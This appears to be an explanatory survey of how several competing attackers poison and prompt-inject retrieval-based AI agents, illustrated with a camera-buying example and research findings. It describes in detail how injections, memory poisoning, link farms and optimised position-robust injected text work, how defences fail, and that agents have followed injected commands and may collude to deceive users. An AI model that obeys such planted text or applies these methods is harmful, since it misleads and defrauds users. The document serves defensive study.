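# Several adversaries with partial control over one agent's inputs

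## An agent that reads from many untrusted parties

An AI agent here means a language model that gathers text from outside sources and then answers a question, makes a recommendation or acts for a user. Much of that text comes from people whom neither the user nor the model's developer knows, and some of them want the agent to give a particular answer. Each of them writes only part of what the agent reads, so how much each one influences the result depends on what everyone else has written as well as on the agent.

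Suppose a user asks an agent which camera to buy, and the agent searches the web and reads ten pages. Independent reviewers, a test laboratory and camera owners on a forum wrote five. Maker A wrote two: a comparison on its own site and a review on a second site that does not disclose its owner. Its rival, maker B, wrote two more. The last page belongs to a fake shop that takes card payments and ships nothing. None of the pages carries a reliable mark to show the agent who is behind it.

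### From question to answer

Most such agents rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe as two steps in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A retriever scores the documents in a collection by their similarity to the question and returns the k most similar. The language model then writes an answer from the question and those k documents. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the same process into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered response, because attackers and defenders can intervene at different points.

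Commercial search engines add an earlier step, in which the model writes queries and searches for pages. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet service to a small ChatGPT model with web search and recorded its searches and citations. For each question, the model wrote about four short queries rather than searching for the user's own words, and it added a brand that the user had not named to 28% of these queries. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 of the web addresses it cited had come up in its own searches. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of a results list but only 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. When the researchers asked the same question twice on one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by 2.7%.

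A page must therefore win one of a limited number of places, or slots, before its text can have any effect. The number of slots varies by product and by question. As a rough guide, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, counted 14.7 cited sources per answer for ChatGPT and between seven and nine for Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. For questions with several constraints, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) reports 3.4 for ChatGPT and 17.7 for Perplexity. Citations undercount slots, since a model also reads pages that it does not cite, but ten is a fair round number for the camera example.

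The answer depends on the model's existing associations with brands as well as on the slots. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, Chen and Koudas found no cited page that named it either. The model already had such associations for internet providers, and it will have some for cameras.

Attackers misuse this pipeline in two main ways. Poisoning means planting documents in the searchable collection so that the retriever fetches them and they mislead the model. It can fail at either point: the retriever may pass the document over, or the model may read it and remain unmoved. Prompt injection means placing text in a source that the model obeys as an instruction instead of reading as data. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to the way developers build these systems, with their own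 instructions and strangers' text in a single stretch of natural language and no dependable boundary between them. (In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, as *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of how to test agents against injection, points out.)

Maker A could publish a false laboratory result, which is poisoning, or hide a line telling AI models to recommend its camera, which is prompt injection. One page can contain both. As a defence, an agent could in principle refuse every instruction it finds on a web page, but if it also refused the facts, it would have little basis for choosing a camera. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls tasks that rely on outside text in this way "context-dependent tasks" and finds that existing defences neglect them.

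Prompt injection still works on strong models, though most attempts fail. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Contestants could try repeatedly, so this rate is a poor estimate of the danger from any one page and is more informative about what a patient attacker can eventually find.

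### Slots, honest pages and attackers

Write *k* for the number of slots and *h* for the number that hold honest pages. Attackers hold the rest. Attacker *i* controls *b*ᵢ slots and has a target answer *t*ᵢ, the output it wants the agent to give. If there are *n* attackers, then

*h* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ = *k*.

| Who wrote the pages | Slots | Output they want |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, laboratory, forum members | *h* = 5 | None in particular |
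| Maker A | 2 | "Buy A's camera" |
| Maker B | 2 | "Buy B's camera" |
| Fake shop | 1 | "Buy it from this shop", whatever the camera |

A coalition is a set of sources that push for the same output, whether one party runs them all or several parties coordinate. Its size, *c*, is the number of slots it holds. *c* is at most *k* − *h*, which is five here, and reaches that maximum only if every attacker pushes for the same output.

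"Honest" means only that no attacker wrote any of the text. An honest reviewer can be mistaken, and honest reviewers often disagree. Some pages have several authors. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, assumes that attackers may own whole websites or post inside trusted ones, through advertisements, forum posts or product reviews, but do not control every site the agent visits. In this notation, a magazine's review with one planted comment underneath it counts as the attacker's slot. This cautious convention makes *h* smaller than a casual reader of the ten pages would estimate.

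In the model that Chen and colleagues use, each attacker may publish a fixed number of new documents but may not delete or alter anyone else's. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), which tests models against injections close to the user's own task, also limits attackers to "addition-only" injections, which leave the original information in place. Attackers can still harm other people's pages this way, because *k* is fixed and each planted page that wins a slot pushes another page out.

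Some attackers also try to make an agent ignore the sources they cannot edit. Khodayari and colleagues found 540 pages, all on one site, with text telling AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its subject and to trust no other source. A model that obeyed would in effect rely only on text the attacker controls.

Attackers vary in how much they know. Maker A can guess what buyers ask but not the exact wording, which search engines rewrite anyway, so it has to write for the topic. Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers target a topic or event rather than a literal query. Their attackers can query the language model but cannot see its internal workings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* assumes a much better-informed attacker, who knows the task and can roughly predict the agent's plan, on the reasoning that a defence that withstands this attacker will also withstand those who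 know less.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues assume that each attacker writes without knowing about its rivals or seeing their text. This seems right for a first attempt but less so for later ones, since maker A can ask the agent about cameras as easily as any customer and read the pages it cites. In a side experiment, they let one attacker see the other's planted text before writing its own, and most attackers did better as a result.

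### Four relations between attackers

The fake shop's operator doesn't care which camera maker wins, because a sale of either camera would yield the user's card number. Shops like this do reach buyers. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test by the company Podqi, with questions about roughly 151 brands, in which risky shopping sites turned up in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Attackers on the open web are probably often indifferent to one another's aims. The 15,300 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed include roughly 1,500 meant to improve somebody's reputation, 4,000 to protect a site's data and 3,000 to expose visiting bots. Google scanned a public web archive and found pranks, promotion of one business over others, attempts to keep AI agents away and a little attempted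 theft and destruction, with malicious cases up 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of these writers have never heard of one another, but they still affect one another, because an indifferent attacker's page takes up a slot that another attacker's page could have filled.

Makers A and B compete for an outcome that only one of them can get. The user will buy one camera, so if the agent recommends A's, B has failed. The conflict comes from the user's question as much as from the makers. If the user had asked for three cameras worth considering, both makers could have succeeded.

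If the fake shop is replaced by a real dealer who earns a commission on A's cameras and agrees with A on what each will publish, the two are coordinating, and A's coalition grows from two slots to three. Coordination can also give each passage a different role. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes an attacker who plans several passages as a set, in which some support the target answer directly and others give reasons to be wary of the evidence for the correct one. Passages written separately would tend to repeat the same assertion in similar words. Passages in a coordinated set can also look harmless when read one at a time. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, raises this difficulty for groups of AI agents that secretly work together to deceive a user.

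Attackers who oppose each other on one claim can be allies on another. A and B disagree about which camera is best, but both would like the agent to warn buyers off a cheaper model from maker C. Each has its own reason to write that C's cameras break, so they don't need to coordinate. The size of a coalition therefore depends on the claim. Neither maker has more than two of the ten slots to promote its own camera, but together they have four to claim that C's camera is unreliable. If only two of the five honest pages mention C, the false claim has a majority among the pages that address it.

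### Three kinds of harm

The agent may give the answer an attacker wanted, a wrong answer that no attacker wanted, or no answer.

For a factual question, the meaning of "wrong" is clear. For a recommendation, the natural benchmark is the answer the agent would have given from honest pages alone, and a harm is a departure from that answer caused by the attackers' text.

Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the security property they violate. Integrity attacks push a system towards content the attacker chose, availability attacks make it refuse or fail to answer, and confidentiality attacks extract private data. These categories describe what attackers intend, so they don't fit well when the agent gives a wrong answer that nobody intended. Such answers can easily arise when several parties write at once. If A's pages criticize B's camera and B's pages criticize A's, the agent may drop both and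 recommend a third camera that is worse than either.

An agent can also fail to answer without any attacker intending it. If it finds ten pages that flatly contradict each other, it may reasonably say that it does not know. But some attackers do want to keep an agent from answering. *LoopTrap* (2026) studies attacks meant only to stop an agent from recognising that it has finished, so that it keeps working and running up costs. Google found a site that tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never stops loading.

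Researchers usually measure only the harm that an attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the output is the attacker's target answer. In practice, Chen and colleagues count a success on short factual questions whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the response. With several attackers, a reply that the answer is either X or Y therefore counts as a success for both the attacker behind X and the attacker behind Y. For agents that carry out tasks, *PIPETTE* counts the runs in which the agent followed the injected instructions. It scores the user's own task separately, because an agent can do both in one run.

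### The single-attacker assumption

Chen and colleagues observe that nearly all earlier work on poisoning tests one attacker at a time. The designers of many defences simplify the problem in a similar way. They assume a fixed number of bad sources, which can contain anything, and check whether the answer is still correct. One example is RobustRAG, which Xu and colleagues describe as combining outputs under a limit on the number of corrupted passages. Another is the older theory of Byzantine faults, which deals with components that may give false outputs in coordination.

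Treating the five bad pages as one united adversary is too pessimistic for the camera question. It sets them against five honest pages, a tie that no counting rule can break. In fact, three rivals control two, two and one of the bad pages, so if four of the five honest pages favour the same camera, a simple count finds it. An agent built to withstand five united pages might refuse a question it could have answered well. There is still a good argument for the pessimistic assumption. The agent cannot see who owns which page, and two apparent rivals may be one company, but a guarantee that holds against any five bad pages holds however they are divided among owners.

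Experiments with a lone attacker err in the other direction. If each interested party can get two pages into the ten slots, one attacker leaves eight honest pages, while four attackers leave only two. Chen and colleagues argue that the questions most worth attacking are those in which several parties have a stake, so having several attackers may well be normal for the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

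Rivalry also makes each attacker's success rate a misleading measure of the risk to the user. When Chen and colleagues set poisoning methods against one another, most methods had much lower success rates. Suppose, though, that three attackers with mutually exclusive targets each succeed in 30% of trials. Each is less successful than a lone attacker who succeeds in half, but together they cause the user to get a planted answer in 90% of trials.

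## How each party gets its text into the agent's input

A search ranking usually decides which pages fill the agent's ten slots, and website owners manipulated such rankings long before language models read the results. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants an AI search engine to recommend its car. The company must first get into the top results, despite defences that search engines have refined for more than twenty years.

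### Ranking by links and the alliances it encouraged

PageRank, the best-known method of ranking pages by their links, scores each page by the share of time that a reader wandering the web at random would spend on it. At each step, the reader follows a link on the current page with probability *c*, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. If the web has *N* pages, random jumps alone give each page a score of (1 − *c*)/*N*, and each page passes a fraction *c* of its score on through its links.

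Even a worthless page has some score to pass on, so a spammer can collect score by creating many pages. A link farm consists of one target page, which the spammer wants people to find, and many boosting pages that exist to link to it. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out the best design for a farm of fixed size. Every boosting page links only to the target, the target links back to boosting pages, and no link leaves the farm. Domain fees, hosting and labour limit the number of pages. Spammers also get links from outside the farm, for instance by posting on unmoderated bulletin boards.

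Suppose two spammers each own a farm with 100 boosting pages. It is convenient to multiply all scores by *N*, so that a page with no incoming links scores 0.15. The boosting pages in one farm then start with 15 between them and pass 12.75 to the target, which has 0.15 of its own, for a total of 12.9. In a separate farm, the target's score *t* also travels out to the boosting pages and back. Random jumps take 15% of it in each direction, so

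*t* = 12.9 + 0.85² *t*, which gives *t* = 46.5.

Now the spammers delete the links from their targets to the boosting pages and link the two targets to each other. Each target's score reaches the other target in one step and loses 15% only once:

*t* = 12.9 + 0.85 *t*, which gives *t* = 86.

Both targets gain 85% without either spammer building a new page. The 202 pages have a combined score of 202 before and after the alliance, so the targets' gain comes from the boosting pages, which fall from about 0.55 each to 0.15. The spammers don't need anyone to find those pages. Two equal farms gain nothing if the spammers link the targets to each other but keep the links from the targets to the boosting pages.

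Spammers have more reason to disagree about an alliance when their link farms differ in size. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated scores for ten farms with 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages. When the targets form a ring, each linking to the next, the largest farm does worse than it would alone, so its owner should leave or charge the others for staying. When every target links to every other, all ten gain, and the smallest gains most. Existing members also have reason to turn small farms away. Two allied farms with 20 and 10 boosting pages both gain from a third only if it has at least 16. The spammers don't need to share any aim beyond ranking well, so one target can sell cameras and another casino games.

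Such efficient structures are also easy to spot. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a method that recalculates each page's score with random jumps only to pages known to be good, then flags pages whose score drops sharply. It flagged 25,000 of the 31 million sites in the AltaVista search engine's August 2003 index, and roughly 95% of those flagged were targets of very large farms. Spammers can respond with less regular farms, though these raise the score less.

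### Retrieval by embedding

Many agents also search collections without using links, such as a product catalogue or a company's files. These systems usually rely on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every document in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's vector, measures the cosine of the angle between that vector and each document's vector (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions), and fetches the *k* documents with the highest values. Unless the designers add other signals, the ranking ignores a document's age and source, so a page that appeared this morning is ranked the same way as a laboratory's ten-year-old test archive.

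A planted text can do well on many questions at once by lying between them. Take ten questions about cameras, each with a cosine of 0.64 to every other, and ten honest pages, each of which matches one question perfectly. For any given question, the matching page scores 1 and the other nine score 0.64. An attacker adds a page whose vector points along the average of the ten questions. In general, such a page has a cosine of

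√((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

to each of *n* questions whose cosine to one another is *r*. Here that is 0.82. The planted page therefore comes second on all ten questions, and if there are ten slots, it pushes out one of the honest pages every time.

This works because the questions are related. For ten completely unrelated questions, the same formula gives only 0.32, so one text cannot cover everything. Within a topic, though, the method suits an attacker such as maker A, who cannot predict the exact query.

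An attacker can change a page's vector only by changing its words. But anyone with the same embedding model, or a similar one, can compute the vector of a draft and keep the edits that bring it closer to a set of likely questions. Getting a page retrieved can conflict with making it persuasive to the language model. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make it harder to retrieve.

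Martinez notes that commercial engines add further hurdles, since they may not search at all and may reorder what they retrieve. Most experiments begin after these steps, with the page already in the model's input. Martinez found good evidence that changing such a page can change the answer, but found no technique with a lasting effect, across several engines, on whether they find the page. The arithmetic above therefore shows why one text can cover a topic, but doesn't estimate how easily an attacker could get into ChatGPT's results.

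### Why a full list makes everyone a rival

Under any ranking method, a new page gets into the agent's input only if it scores higher than the page in the last slot. Each page that does so raises the score all the others need.

If the fake shop's page ranks tenth and maker B publishes a third page that ranks seventh, the shop's page drops to eleventh and out of the agent's input, even though B has no conflict with the shop. If the forum thread had been tenth, the camera owners would have lost their place instead, and they would be less likely than the shop to regain it because they have no commercial reason to study rankings.

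Lower places on the list are probably easier to take, and Shen and colleagues assume this in their model of an attacker. A newcomer therefore mostly threatens to displace pages near the cutoff, and a well-established laboratory test may stay on the list despite a good deal of spam.

With more attackers, their pages increasingly displace one another. Four attackers with three strong pages each have twelve pages for ten slots, so at least two of those pages get no slot even if no honest page remains. This crowding is probably one reason most poisoning methods did worse against rivals in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

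### Writing on other people's pages, in tools and in memory

An attacker can avoid this contest by adding text to something the agent will read anyway.

| Where the text goes | Who can write there | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A web page of one's own | Anyone | Domain, hosting and the effort of ranking |
| Comments and forum posts | Usually anyone with an account | A few minutes, and getting past moderators |
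| Product reviews | Account holders, on some sites only buyers | The same, plus a purchase where the site requires one |
| Marketplace listings and job advertisements | Sellers and employers | A listing fee, if any |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Building a tool and persuading someone to connect it |
| An assistant's stored memory | The user, and anyone whose planted request the assistant obeys | A website plugin and one click by the user |

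An attacker's comment under a magazine's camera review benefits from the magazine's search ranking. It displaces no other page, but the review's slot no longer counts as honest. Several attackers can comment under the same review, so they compete less directly than they would for separate slots. According to Google's spam policies, which cover planted comments and forum posts, site owners are often unaware of such material.

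A tool's developer gets text into the agent's input by writing the tool's description. An agent that can call outside software, for example to compare prices, reads a short description of each available tool to decide which one to use. The description can be in the input before the agent searches for anything, and it appears again in every task for which the tool is available. The difficulty for an attacker is getting the tool onto the agent's list of available tools.

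Text placed in an assistant's memory lasts longest, because many assistants store facts about a user and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to add themselves to this memory. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for the summary the user expects, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the company can influence later answers even when a rival outranks it in search and none of its own pages reach the assistant's input.

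Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may extend that trust to strangers' comments on it, a danger the companies may not have considered.

### What the field counts can and cannot show

Khodayari and colleagues made the broadest measurement, searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (distinct server names) out of 24.8 million.

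Site operators put 81% of these injections on their own sites, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. Another 18% were in content such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, on 25 hosts. Just under 2% were in comments and other user posts, but these 220 injections were spread across 81 hosts.

This is a minimum count of injections, because Khodayari and colleagues could have missed other languages, disguised wording, pages behind a login and sites that show one version to AI agents and another to everyone else. The number of independent parties may be lower than the count suggests. In a larger collection, which included results from two services that scan internet servers, 1,018 of 2,042 hosts carried the same template, and one operator or one piece of software could be behind most of them. The counts also don't measure how often an agent reads these pages. Injections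 were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. When the researchers gave 13 models a sample of the pages to summarise, the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs.

The practice has lasted for at least a year. Of the affected pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

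Google scanned monthly archives of two to three billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess the context, and then had people review the results. Google published no totals, so the 32% rise it reported in malicious cases over three months could be from a very small number. The scan also left out most social media, where other observers have seen injections.

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found. One contained instructions for an agent with payment access to send $5,000, and another contained instructions to delete files. Others, including one with a request for a poem about corn, look more like jokes or protests by site owners. Without a figure for how many pages Forcepoint examined, we can't tell from these ten cases how common such pages are. Sewani takes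 the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying an example they had seen online would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

Microsoft's evidence on memory is the clearest sign that many separate businesses are doing the same thing. Its researchers examined 60 days of web addresses from email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory" automates most of the process, so a company needs little more than a plugin. However, these figures count attempts, and Microsoft reports that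 success varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The figures also don't include the number of clicks, or any buttons on web pages whose addresses never appeared in the emails.

The Pravda network, a state-linked group of pro-Russian sites, works on a far larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the number of sites at about 150. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network has 182 domains and publishes 3.6 million articles a year, according to Sadeghi, who led research on the network at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with roughly 6,000 a day in 2024, according to Pulse-Z.

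An agent answering a single question will read at most a few of the articles, so output on this scale does not translate directly into influence. But among millions of articles there is likely to be one on almost any obscure claim, and for such claims there may be few honest pages to outrank. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia contributors using the network's sites as sources, so its material can also reach agents through pages they have more reason to trust.

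NewsGuard tested leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest. Every question concerned a claim already in circulation, so the 33.5% figure does not apply to all answers about Russia. The test also does not establish that the network caused the errors, because the sites mostly copy other outlets and a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from the original.

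### What search companies now forbid

Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search engine. According to PPC Land (2026), this clarification of 15 May 2026 applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Those rules already prohibited hidden text, pages produced in bulk to influence rankings, and excessive link exchanges, so the bargain between the two link farms would break them. Offending sites may fall in the rankings or disappear from the results.

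Microsoft acted earlier on injections, telling website owners in 2024 not to place them on pages that Bing's language models might read, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. Violations could lead to demotion or removal. A revision in February 2026 expanded this rule into a full section. According to Search Engine Journal, the new guidelines also address text written to trigger citations or AI responses. Such text will be hard to distinguish from ordinary generative engine optimization, the rewriting of pages so that AI search systems cite them more. The new introduction, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026), extends the guidelines to Copilot and to the search results that Microsoft supplies to other AI systems.

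Some attackers pay an established site to host their pages so that the pages benefit from its reputation. Google prohibits this when the main purpose is to exploit the host's ranking. It may penalise the pages for searchers outside the European Economic Area, but for searchers inside it, Google may only stop counting the pages as part of the host site and let them rank on their own merits.

Penalties of this kind should deter maker A, which has a valuable website to lose, more than a fake shop that can quickly register a new domain. They also work mainly through search rankings, which tool descriptions and requests that a user's click delivers to an assistant don't pass through.

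## What a single source can do to an answer built from many

Once maker A's page wins one of the ten slots, most systems join it with the other nine pages into one long text, rather than scoring each page separately and adding up the scores. The language model then calculates each word of its answer from the whole text. A sentence on A's page can therefore change how the model interprets a laboratory's test results, even though A cannot edit them.

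This also makes a page's effect hard to predict from the page alone. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web paragraphs that supported opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which answer each model gave. They also had models rate how convincing single paragraphs were. The ratings had little relation to which answer the models gave when they saw both paragraphs.

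### Commanding, asserting and discrediting

A source can give the model commands through prompt injection, or make a claim, such as maker A's false laboratory result. It can also discredit other sources, for example by claiming that maker B pays the forum's members.

If the model obeys a command on one page, the other nine pages hardly matter. An assertion has to compete with honest claims on the same point, but a page that discredits other sources can remove several of those claims at once. If four of the five honest pages favour maker D's camera, it leads A's by four pages to two. If one of A's pages then leads the model to dismiss three of those four as paid advertising, A's camera leads by two pages to one.

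Discrediting also occurs in ordinary journalism. One paragraph that Wan and colleagues collected comes from a Reuters article reporting that the World Health Organization's cancer research agency was about to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. In that paragraph, the head of a sweetener industry association dismisses the agency's review as based on "widely discredited research". An agent can't ignore all such attacks, because some are true, as when a page correctly exposes a fake review.

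A command is hard to tell from an assertion when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. If the user wants to know which camera to buy, "choose A's camera" could be an injected instruction or a reviewer's opinion. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing attacks and defences, found that injection can turn into plain disinformation in such cases and that many defences then stop working. A filter that removes instructions would still leave the false claim in place.

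*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections by nine properties, including whether the text concerns the user's topic and whether it aims to change the agent's choice of tools or only the content of its answer. An order to email the user's files elsewhere is off-topic and changes what the agent does. A planted recommendation, as in attacks that push an AI search engine to favour one product, is on-topic and changes only what the agent tells the user. Developers can block the first by restricting the agent's actions, but such restrictions don't stop a planted recommendation when the agent's whole job is to summarise reviews.

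### One planted review among a hundred

An attacker that controls only one source usually doesn't know what the other sources contain or where its own text will appear among them. Many older injection attacks relied on coming after everything they were meant to override, and often failed when text from an honest source followed. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that works in any position.

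The attacker starts with a model whose internal workings are public. For any draft text, the attacker can calculate how likely this model is to give the target answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means a better attack. For a draft *x*, Wang, Jia and Gong minimise

*L*(*x*) = the average of −log *P*(target answer | instruction, *x* and the other sources in random order).

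The average covers different sets of other sources and different orders. The attacker doesn't have the real reviews, so another language model writes stand-ins from public details such as the product's name and description.

A small example shows why the average matters. An attacker has two drafts, either of which could appear in any of ten positions. When placed last, the first draft makes the target answer 90% likely, but anywhere else it makes the answer only 1% likely. The second draft makes it 50% likely in every position. An attacker who tested only the last position would pick the first draft, because its loss there is 0.11 and the second draft's is 0.69. Over all ten positions, the first draft has an average loss of 4.2, while the second still has 0.69.

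Ten sources can appear in 3.6 million orders, so the attacker can test a draft on only a few of them at a time, and a draft may do well by luck. The search method therefore keeps a shortlist of drafts, tests them again on new samples of orders and averages the results.

Wang, Jia and Gong tested twelve models, of which seven had public weights, two were commercial and three were trained to resist injection. The models had to summarise Amazon reviews, summarise news articles and answer questions from several documents. In each task, one planted source was meant to make the model give a fixed reply, such as a statement that the product was useless. The table gives average success rates for the seven models with public weights.

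| | Product reviews | News articles | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per task | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Older attack designed for a single source | 5.9% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| New search, one fixed order | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| Standard search, average over orders | 28.0% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| New search, average over orders | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

The attack did as well against 99 honest reviews as against a handful of news articles. Averaging over orders added 8 to 13 percentage points, and the new search method added considerably more. The planted text also didn't have to be written for a specific product, since texts developed on ten tasks succeeded in 96% to 98% of trials on the other ninety.

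These results come mostly from small models that the attacker could inspect. Six of the seven models have between four and eight billion parameters. Against GPT-4o, a text developed on five other models succeeded in 24% of trials. The rate rose to 95.2% when the researchers used the word probabilities that GPT-4o's interface returned, which took 120,000 queries. The resulting text also succeeded in 87.3% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both commercial models are now several generations old.

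The researchers also tested the attack on the Amazon reviews against several defences. Putting a label before each review to mark where it began left the success rate at 96.3%. Another defence removed one review at random, generated an answer, repeated this 50 times and took the majority answer. The attack still succeeded in 99.3% of trials, which is unsurprising, since removing one review in a hundred leaves the planted one in place 99% of the time. Answering from each source separately would at least stop the planted review from affecting the answers drawn from the others.

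Special training was more effective. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's instruction over injected ones, cut the success rate to 63.8%. Further training on examples of this attack lowered it to 53.3%, but the rate rose to 81.0% when the attackers changed the form of their text. Two detectors that checked reviews one at a time missed 93% and 80% of the planted reviews after the attackers adapted to them.

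### How models settle conflicting claims

An assertion seems to have less influence on an answer as the number of documents grows. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which measures how biased documents affect a model's answers, reports this effect for any single position. An attacker who relies on false claims therefore needs to give them more weight than the honest claims have.

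In 2024, the easiest way for a single source to sway an answer was to look relevant. Wan and colleagues edited paragraphs and measured how often each version won. Adding a prefix that said the text was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the style more objective had little effect or lowered it. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they showed that models and people could judge the same evidence very differently.

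More recent models do respond to the source of a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about a fictional person, product or event. The sources were fictional too, so the models couldn't draw on what they had learned about real ones. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

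Repetition overturned this ranking when the researchers set a government agency against social media accounts. When two accounts each posted the same table, every model switched to the accounts' version, and the preference measure moved by an average of 34 percentage points. When one account posted the table twice, the measure moved by 30 points, although no second source had confirmed the table. When both accounts appeared above a single copy, it moved by only 6 points and the models kept the government's version. The models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of supporters. Maker A can therefore gain almost as much by repeating a claim as by finding a second source for it.

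Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79%. Schuster and colleagues had the models choose an answer without reasoning first, so models that reason at length may do better.

When the documents are realistic, the number supporting each answer also matters. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. A question about Michael Jordan's year of birth, for instance, has one correct answer for the basketball player and another for the professor. Some valid answers have more supporting documents than others, and some documents are false or irrelevant. A model passes only if it gives every valid answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B passed on 32.6%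 of questions when it read all the documents together.

The researchers then varied one thing at a time. With two valid answers and no false documents, raising the support for one answer from one document to three cut performance by up to 8%, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. Performance fell much further, by 46%, when each valid answer had one document and the researchers added up to three documents that supported the same false answer.

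To reduce these effects, Wang, Prasad and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the model answers from each document. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies may then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. This raised Llama's score on RAMDocs only to 34.4%. The score rose more on FaithEval, from 27.3% to 43.1%. FaithEval is an existing test with conflicting documents but a single correct answer. The false documents in both tests contained wrong facts but no injected commands. A command might still spread from one copy to the others through the shared summary.

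The order of documents can matter even when there are only two. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) asked six small models 920 yes-or-no health questions. The models were right 82.4% of the time without any document, 91.6% with a correct one and 42.5% with an incorrect one. With both documents, they were right 82.5% of the time if the correct one came first and 71.4% if it came second. Reversing the order changed between 11% and 25% of answers, depending on the model.

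Larger models seem less sensitive to position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one useful document at different points among 20. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 percentage points, and models that reason at length were almost unaffected. However, none of the other documents was chosen to support a different answer. The test measures whether a model can find a fact in any position, while the health questions measure which of two opposing claims it adopts. Strong models could be good at finding a fact wherever it appears and still favour whichever camera review they read first.

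### How well current models resist commands

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports how well Google's Gemini models and three Chinese models with public weights resisted AI attackers. Each of the 100 test scenarios gave the model a task with several tools, and the attackers could add text to the output of one tool. They succeeded if the model then made a particular tool call, unrelated to its task, with almost exactly the right details. In one scenario, the model was booking a tutoring session and the attackers wanted it to record someone's blood pressure.

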